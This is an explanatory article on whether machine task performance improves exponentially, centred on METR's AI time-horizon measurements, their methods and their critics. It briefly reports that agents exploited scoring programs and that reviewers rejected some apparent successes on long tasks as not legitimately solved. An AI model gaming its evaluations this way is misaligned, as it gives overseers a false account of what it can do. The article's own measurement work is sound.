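# Is machine task performance improving exponentially? The claim, the measurements, and the cases of towel folding, surgery, cooking and warfare

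## What the claim says and what exponential growth means

People who write about robots and artificial intelligence (AI) often say that the complexity of the tasks machines can perform grows exponentially. In the popular version, robots that fold towels today will cook dinner some years from now, and later robots will operate on patients or fight wars. Engineers, futurists and journalists developed this claim over roughly sixty years from a real regularity in computer chip manufacturing, several forecasts about thinking machines and, since 2025, a widely shared chart of the length of tasks AI systems can handle.

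A nearly complete specimen appears in The Globalist's *What Happens When the Robots Take Over?* (2014). The writer takes a robot that needed 24 minutes to fold a towel and applies Moore's law to it, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ten doublings bring the calendar to 2034 and the folding time down by a factor of 1,024, to 1.4 seconds. Surgery follows a little later, "presumably only after they have got towel folding down cold". (The writer does hedge, citing an old rule of the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth that software gets sluggish faster than chips get quick.)

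Pieter Abbeel, whose Berkeley laboratory built the best-known towel folder of those years, was more careful and did not claim any rate of progress. In the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), he presented laundry as practice for building systems that could do far more complex jobs, such as a surgical robot, then barely conceived, that might tie knots for a surgeon. Five years later, The Kurzweil Library's *Deep learning helps robots perfect skills* (2016) listed possible uses of the towel-folding robot, from housekeeping to assisting in "highly detailed surgery". The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil connected exponential growth to warfare in *May the Smartest Machine Win*, where he predicted, on the basis that Moore's law would continue to hold, a century in which intelligent machines are crucial to military success.

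### A trend, a curve and a transfer

The claim combines three assertions, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. The first is that machines' scores on a set of tasks, measured year after year, have gone up. The second is that the scores fit an exponential curve, rising by a constant factor in each equal period, and will continue to do so. The third is that the curve applies to other tasks, so that one fitted to software tests or towel folding also holds for surgery. Extrapolation means carrying a measured trend beyond the dates, tasks or fields it came from, and the popular claim does this twice, by extending the trend to future dates and to different kinds of work.

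On this view, the towel calculation for 2034 is missing its first part, because it has only one folding time and a curve borrowed from chips. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger example. It opens by stating that AI "is advancing exponentially" and supports this with a trend, a doubling about every seven months in the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete. From this, the paper calculates that systems become over three times more capable each year, and it projects models roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) by 2030. It says it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

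Inferring ability at one task from ability at another usually works for people, because someone who can perform one demanding task tends to have broad competence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in Association for Advancing Automation's *Why AI Won't Overtake the World, but Is Worth Watching* that we wrongly assume the same of machines, since a program can play superb chess without knowing that it is playing a game. The progression from towel folding to surgery also ranks tasks by how much training a person needs, and that order may be wrong for robots. Abbeel said in WAMC's *Robots Are Really Bad at Folding Towels* (2015) that the things children learn up to the age of ten are the hardest to get a robot to do.

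### Growth by a constant factor

In everyday speech "exponential" often just means "fast". Here it means growth by a constant factor in each equal period, however large or small the factor. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time. Setting t to 12 gives the factor by which the quantity grows in a year. A doubling time of 7 months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. With 4 months the factor is 2³ = 8, and with 3.6 months it is about 10.

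These modest differences in doubling time lead to enormous differences in forecasts for a decade from now. Over just six years, a 7-month doubling time multiplies the starting value by about 1,250, while a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about a million. (Halving the doubling time squares the factor, whatever the span.) Forecasts of when a given level will be reached differ less. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is just under six years at 7 months each and three years at 3.6.

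Kurzweil often illustrates exponential growth with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares, half the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, which is one large field's worth. The full board takes about 18 million trillion. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined, so people living through exponential growth tend to feel at any point that it has only just begun.

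On an ordinary graph, such a series looks almost flat and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. Three other shapes matter for the argument.

| Shape | In each equal period the quantity | Doubling time | On a logarithmic scale |
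|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | grows by the same amount | lengthens | rises ever more gently |
| Exponential | grows by the same factor | constant | straight line |
| S-curve (logistic) | grows by nearly the same factor at first, then by less and less | constant at first, then lengthens until doublings stop | straight, then flattens at a ceiling |
| Faster than exponential | grows by a rising factor | shrinks | bends upward |

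The early part of an S-curve is exponential for all practical purposes. For example, an S-curve with a ceiling at 1,000 times its starting value grows 31-fold over five of its initial doubling times, while a true exponential grows 32-fold. No realistic test of AI systems could detect that difference. After ten such periods, the S-curve has grown about 506-fold and the exponential 1,024-fold. After fifteen, the figures are 970 and 32,768. According to doc.surf's *Technological singularity*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook of AI, hold that improvement in any particular technology tends to follow an S-curve.

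In hyperbolic growth, an extreme form of faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, say eight months, then four, then two. Infinitely many doublings then fit into sixteen months, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. This is a "singularity" in the mathematical sense, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains as the point where a function breaks down, usually because it has gone toward infinity. An exponential has no such point because it is finite on every date. Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the technological "Singularity", concedes that growth rates stay finite in his version too.

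The two get mixed up even in criticism. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice, and takes as his example Kurzweil's reckoning that progress doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on. Read literally, that series is hyperbolic: 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … comes to 28 years, after which progress is infinite. The absurdity is real, but a constant doubling time would not produce it. (A constant doubling time runs into physical limits as well, only without a date built into the formula.)

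### From transistor counts to thinking machines

The habit of speaking this way goes back to an engineer's forecast about manufacturing costs. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that at any given time, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Using fewer raises the packaging cost per component, and using more makes too many chips defective. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50. It had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason for this growth to stop for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

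Industry met Moore's forecast. He then slowed it to a doubling every two years, as Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts, partly because newer chip designs packed components less densely than memory chips did. Over a decade, that revision cuts the growth factor from 1,024 to 32. Even in the model case of exponential growth, the doubling time went from one year to two within ten years of the trend's discovery.

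Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the hardware trend to machine intelligence. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he estimated the gap between computers and the brain at a factor of one million and argued that electronics could close it in ten years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) set out a calculation of the brain's computing power that others could check. The human retina performs about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec then extrapolated the trend in computer prices and projected that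 home computers would have that much power before 2030.

This measure ranks every task by the computing power it requires. Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), whose phrase "exponentially growing robot complexity" comes closest to the modern wording, compares robots to animals. A robot with a lizard's 5,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) does simple chores, one with a mouse's 100,000 MIPS can be trained, one with a monkey's 5 million MIPS can rehearse mentally, and one with a human's 100 million MIPS can reason abstractly. If that is right, robots that can fold towels will be able to perform surgery within the next few generations of chips, without any separate advance.

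Moravec acknowledged in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) that this was an assumption. If it is wrong, he wrote, people will someday find particular skills that robots lack even after their computers match the whole brain. By his own account, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. That explains the slow progress in those decades, but it leaves unclear whose computer the curve should follow. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem with Moravec in March 1998, in an exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published. Hanson observed that if the median researcher's machine determines the rate of progress, one could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else.

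Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, went further and claimed that exponential growth is a law of technology in general. His best evidence is a plot of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, so the line bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. He accepts that every technology levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, which had replaced relays. The long exponential is then a chain of S-curves. This is a fair description of computing up to 2001, but a law would require a new technology to arrive whenever an old one levels off, and past successions cannot guarantee that.

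Kurzweil's argument gets looser when he moves from computing to progress in general, which he counts in years at the 2001 rate. He says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the next 25 years will bring a century's worth. That total is correct only if each decade's final rate applies to every year in it (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 67. The unit is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because no instrument measures years of progress.

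The latest example is a chart from METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The paper reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AI Digest soon compared this trend to the one in computer chips with *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*. A 2026 New York Times feature, also carried by The Indian Express, made the same comparison but noted that the chart's tasks cover only programming and AI research.

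### What the number counts

Moore's paper said that "complexity" was doubling every year, the same word the popular claim uses. He meant the number of components on a chip, which can be counted, so a chip with 2,000 components is twice as complex in his sense as a chip with 1,000. Surgery may well be more complex than folding a towel, but without a measure of complexity we can't say whether it is ten times more complex or ten thousand. We also can't say whether complexity is growing exponentially.

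The choice of difficulty score can change the shape of the curve, even when every score ranks the tasks and the machines in the same order. If one score doubles every year, its logarithm grows linearly and its square doubles every six months.

Computer chess is a real case. Moravec reports that between 1956 and 1997 the number of move sequences machines could explore grew ten-million-fold, while their rating climbed steadily from 800 to over 2700 points. The search grew exponentially, but the rise in rating looks linear, at very roughly 80 points per doubling of search, some of which must be due to better programming. The rating is a kind of logarithm, though. Under the usual formula, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

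Two measures of one machine can also improve at different rates for physical reasons. Hard disks stored 2,000 bits per square inch in 1957 and a trillion in 2015, according to Computer History Museum's *2015*. That is a doubling about every two years, as with chips. Their speed improved far more slowly because it depends on a spinning disk and a moving arm. Similarly, Abbeel's towel-folding robot cut its time per towel from 20 minutes to a minute and a half, as WAMC reported, but it could still fail on a bundled-up sock.

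METR's researchers measure a task by the minutes or hours a skilled person needs to do it. Time has a true zero and can be doubled, so data can refute a claim that task length is growing exponentially. However, a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as complex. Copying out a telephone directory by hand, for example, takes far longer than tying a surgical knot but is not more complex.

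## How the difficulty of a task is measured in human working time

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon on software tasks in five steps. It builds the tasks, times skilled people on them, runs each agent on every task several times, fits a curve to the agent's passes and failures, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% or 80% success rate. An agent here is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task over many steps without help.

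### From tasks to a single number

The tasks come from three collections. SWAA consists of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with tasks that take about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench adds a handful of AI research problems that take people at least eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of METR's original paper, used 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks from the suite, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

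One of the easiest tasks is looking up a fact on Wikipedia. One of the hardest is writing code that matches payments arriving in different currencies and time zones without recording any twice, which took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Every task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on each other. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as separate one-hour tasks because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task because each fix exposes the next fault.

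METR times contractors as they do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so two successful times of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa (2026), one of the original paper's main authors, puts ordinary averages about 25% higher.

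To test an AI model, METR combines it with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it, and adjusts this set-up on a small separate set of tasks. The resulting agent then attempts every task six times independently (about eight in earlier rounds, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*), with limits on time and on how much text it can generate. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program and rescore them. Each run counts as either a pass or a fail.

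METR then fits a logistic curve, the standard tool for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a number. For one agent, and a task that takes people t minutes,

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(t)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, which is 0 at a 50% chance of success and about 1.39 at 80%. Stronger agents have a higher α. Each doubling of the task length t lowers the log-odds by the slope β. METR estimates α and β for each agent separately, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks so that these families don't dominate the fit.

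At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so α = β · log₂(t), and the 50% horizon is

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

For the 80% horizon, the left side is 1.39 instead, which gives

t₈₀ = t₅₀ · 2^(−1.39/β)

An agent with a 60-minute horizon and an illustrative β of 0.6 has an α of 0.6 × log₂(60), or about 3.54. Its 80% horizon is 60 × 2^(−2.3), or about 12 minutes. The values of α and β also determine the rest of its success curve.

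| Time the task takes a skilled person | Predicted chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A steeper curve brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. With a β of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 23 minutes.

After estimating each model's horizon, METR plots it against the model's release date. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the release dates play no part in the fit, so the exponential growth on the chart is an empirical finding, and they don't challenge it.

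To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs both tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By February 2026, the best model was solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite's 228 tasks. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

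### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would have spent on the task, not the time the agent spends. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go.

A two-hour horizon applies only to the kinds of task in the suite, not to every job that takes a person two hours. METR also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and expects someone who already knows the project to need less time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't do a full day of an experienced employee's work, even if that work is all well-specified programming.

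An agent with a two-hour horizon often passes or fails a given two-hour task consistently, rather than having an even chance on each run. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and METR looked at its record on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all agents, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one agent at one task all had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if only length and luck mattered. Much of the outcome therefore depends on something about the individual task other than its length, and trying again helps less than the curve suggests.

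### How far to trust the human times

METR has no valid measured human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are rarest for the long tasks, which now matter most. In the January 2026 suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time.

A METR note by Alexander Barry (2026) estimates how far off the recorded times are likely to be. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at eight hours could easily take two, or thirty. These random errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times will include more than their share of overestimates, just as the top scorers in an exam include more than their share of lucky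 guessers. Barry's rough correction lowers the horizon of the strongest model of the time, Claude Opus 4.6, by 25 to 40%. He warns against taking it too seriously, because adding a similar amount of noise to the data sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the result.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that the people METR timed were far too small and too biased a sample to represent software engineers, let alone people in general. He reports that HCAST's 140 engineers came mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff, and that the original chart used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR also paid $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slowness. It did pay bonuses for speed and success, including one for whoever finished a task fastest, and it isn't clear which incentive had more effect. Kwa accepts that the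 choice of people matters and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. He defends the small numbers by saying that METR did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because timing experts for hours is very expensive.

Witkin also objects that by METR's own account about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised. In the enlarged suite, METR counts 34 tasks with public instructions and solutions, about 15% of the total. When Barry recalculated the horizons without them, most changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Barry traces the drop almost entirely to the RE-Bench problems, which involve optimising code. This model is generally good at optimising code, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Memorisation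 therefore probably doesn't explain the drop, but a handful of tasks can still shift a leading model's horizon by hours.

METR discards failed human attempts, even though an engineer giving up on a task after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Kwa responds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but he agrees that counting the failures would lengthen the measured times.

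### Why the doubling time survives most of these errors

If hourly pay and an unrepresentative pool of people made every human time twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long. The doubling time would stay the same, because the whole line would move up by a fixed distance on a logarithmic scale. With a seven-month doubling time, even a tenfold error in all the human times would shift the date at which any given horizon is reached by only 23 months.

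An error that varies with task length is more serious. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours, doubling four times, but the long tasks really take people only half as long as the experts guessed. Then the true horizon doubled only three times, and its doubling time is a third longer than the measured one. The longest tasks in the suite are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about thirteen doublings, so one false doubling hardly matters over the full range. That is why Kwa is confident in the long-run trend and less so about recent changes in it. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, since most of the long tasks have no human timings.

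ErnestScribbler (2026) tested much of this in a November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong. METR had treated each human time as exactly known, whereas the reanalysis included the uncertainty in those times when calculating the horizons and doubling times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the horizon of a model nominally at ten hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

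ErnestScribbler could not test for one dangerous bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they would have for the engineers who did the easy ones, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data to settle this.

The shape of the success curve adds some uncertainty. Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and fitting a logistic curve to those failures flattens it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered performance was strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, instead finds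 an 80% horizon about ten times shorter after allowing for how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. I would not rely on any particular 80% horizon until someone reconciles these estimates.

Changing the definition of success affects the doubling time more than any of these corrections. METR requires the same 50% success rate from agents at every task length, although people also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with the success rate that METR's human contractors achieved at each length, and gets a doubling time of 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. METR has played down its human success rates because the contractors had poor incentives to finish long tasks, and a comparison with people who gave up early will make the machines look better than they are. Still, the 10%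 stability holds for errors in the human times under METR's definition of success, but doesn't extend to every sensible definition.

### Is time a measure of difficulty?

Marcus and Davis (2025), in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call human time an arbitrary measure of difficulty, a more basic objection that would apply even if the times were perfectly accurate. The time it takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. They also ask where songwriting should go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. Their more testable claim is that one could probably assemble two reasonable collections of questions, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each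 right.

METR's rule about long tasks would exclude counting the words in a long passage, because that work could be split among many people and is therefore a short task repeated. The rule does not help with songwriting, but METR has no songwriting tasks.

Whether human time predicts what AI finds difficult is in the end an empirical matter, and the answer depends on the tasks. On METR's suite as a whole it predicts well, according to Nguyen and Fithian. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of completing it. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. A time horizon is therefore a fact about an AI system *and* a set of tasks, and on some sets of tasks it may not mean much at all. (METR has itself started to experiment with other units. The Decoder's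 *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget in dollars at which an AI and human experts buy the same amount of improvement. In the first trial, on speeding up the training of a small language model, six AI models scored between $0 and $3,300.)

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian's main result is directly relevant to GPT-4 and the two collections of questions. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a flexible curve, which lets difficulty rise faster over some ranges of human time than others. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which of 26 AI systems passed it, with human time as a predictor.

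The difficulty of tasks for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on data it had not been fitted to, by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results on each group from the other four. It was more accurate than the standard curve on all twelve measures they tried, with the largest gains for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. GPT-4 was therefore a good example for Marcus and Davis to pick. Its horizon of about 4 minutes lies in the only part of METR's suite where human time is a poor indicator of difficulty, and a slightly different mix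 of tasks could have changed the estimate substantially. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

Gregory Lewis (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion in *General capability*, arguing that any statement about how fast AI is improving needs an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI capability. In his view, benchmarks can rank models because a model with a higher score is usually better at the underlying skill, but they can't measure how much better it is. One point on a test may represent a trivial gain or an enormous one.

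### One trend on three scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, deals with the problem by doing without a natural unit. It uses item-response theory, the statistical method behind standardised school tests, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty. Both are estimated from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch can therefore combine many benchmarks into a single score, including benchmarks on which no person has been timed. But the score has no natural zero, so it can't show that one model is twice as capable as another, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

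METR's formula already contains an ability score of this type, α. If all agents have the same slope β, the horizon is 2 raised to the power α/β, so adding a fixed amount to α multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. For example, if β is 0.6 as before and a company releases a new model every seven months, each with an α 0.6 higher than the last, the horizon doubles every seven months.

| Months | Ability score α | 50% time horizon | Chance of success at a one-hour task |
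|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 15 minutes | 23% |
| 7 | 2.9 | 30 minutes | 35% |
| 14 | 3.5 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 21 | 4.1 | 2 hours | 65% |
| 28 | 4.7 | 4 hours | 77% |
| 35 | 5.3 | 8 hours | 86% |
| 42 | 5.9 | 16 hours | 92% |

Across the same seven models, the ability score rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and the success rate at one-hour tasks follows an S-curve. The success rate is already flattening out, as scores on any fixed test must when they approach 100%. None of the three columns is a truer description of the models' progress than the others.

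Something very close to this happens in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian took the ability scores from their own model, which have no unit, and converted them to minutes with the best-fitting exponential formula. The results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). The match was visibly closer than when their model converts ability to human time properly, using the curve with the flat stretch. METR's chart may in effect be a chart of ability with its axis labelled in minutes.

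An ability index like the ECI can therefore rise in a roughly straight line while the time horizon keeps doubling, so the two can give very different impressions of progress. When METR published a record horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, many readers were alarmed. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the existing ECI trend. Part of the difference may be real, since the ECI covers far more than software, and part may be noise, since Mythos's horizon was at the very top of the range METR's tasks could measure.

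Ability scores and time horizons can both show whether progress is speeding up. An ability score behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so it rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate and curves upward when the doubling time shrinks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's finding of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic as a slope on the ECI about twice as steep as before October 2025.

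The unqualified claim that AI capability grows exponentially therefore still lacks a unit, and claims about multiples of capability have the same problem. O'Neill and colleagues' 5,000-fold projection treats a ratio of task lengths as a ratio of capabilities. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is enough to show that this conversion fails.

Lewis's objection applies to treating hours of work as amounts of capability. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that the length of software task an agent completes with a 50% success rate has doubled at a regular pace. One can also extrapolate that trend to predict when the length will reach a month of work, and that prediction can turn out right or wrong.

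The extrapolation is risky because nobody knows how difficulty for AI rises with human time beyond about 30 hours, where METR's older suite ends. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue there. If difficulty rises slowly past that point, horizons will rise quickly even with little improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, horizons will stall while the models improve as fast as before. Nguyen and Fithian also doubt that human time is the best scale for robots. A person can fold a towel in seconds, which makes it one of the easiest tasks on that scale, but Abbeel's robot needed 20 minutes.

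## The measured trend and how well an exponential fits it

METR's chart begins with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. Seven years later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, or roughly 20,000 times as long. That is a little over 14 doublings, or one every 5.8 months on average.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
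|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
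| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 (measured in May) | 16 hours or more | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first three horizons come from METR's older suite. METR did not rerun those models on the enlarged one, partly because that would have meant rewriting much of the software that gives them tools. The choice of suite affects the measured horizon. GPT-5's, for example, was only 2 hours and 18 minutes on the older suite.

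The estimates become less certain towards the bottom of the table. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The top of its interval is 12 times the bottom, a gap of more than three and a half doublings. The interval also extends further above the estimate than below it, because only failures can limit an estimate from above and this model failed too few of the long tasks. Adding long tasks to the suite lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR's corrections are small compared with these intervals. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and lowered that to 12 in March 2026, after it found a mistake in the curve fit. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent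 successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the agents had not solved the task legitimately.

Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the 80% version of the chart looks less ominous. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview. That is a quarter of the model's 16-hour horizon at 50%, which puts it two doublings behind. If that ratio holds, every milestone arrives two doubling times later, but the growth rate is the same. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and expects the same at 99%. It has not measured the 99% trend because that would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

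### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR estimated that the doubling time was about seven months. The estimate depends on which models are included in the fit and which task suite they attempt, as METR showed when it enlarged the suite in January 2026.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using the old values for the oldest models |
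| since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The fall from 196 to 131 days has two causes of about equal size. Leaving out the models from before 2023 takes off 31 days, because progress was faster in later years. Switching to the enlarged suite takes off another 34, but this reflects the change in tasks rather than progress, since the models are mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, making the trend line steeper. Metavert gives METR's later fit, after the March correction, as 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158.

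In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues changed the suite again, adding tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier ones. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than the earlier estimate of 129 days but well inside its interval, and longer than the 89 days METR had found for models released since 2024. The November result therefore confirms that the pace is fast, but it doesn't show that the pace has increased since January.

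Even on the slowest reading of these results, the time horizon doubled in less than the original seven months. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week is 1.7 doublings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February, and GPT-6 Astra was out before METR published on 20 November, so these doublings took at most nine and a half months, or about five and a half months each. This estimate is rough because it assumes the 12-hour figure is accurate and compares horizons from two different suites.

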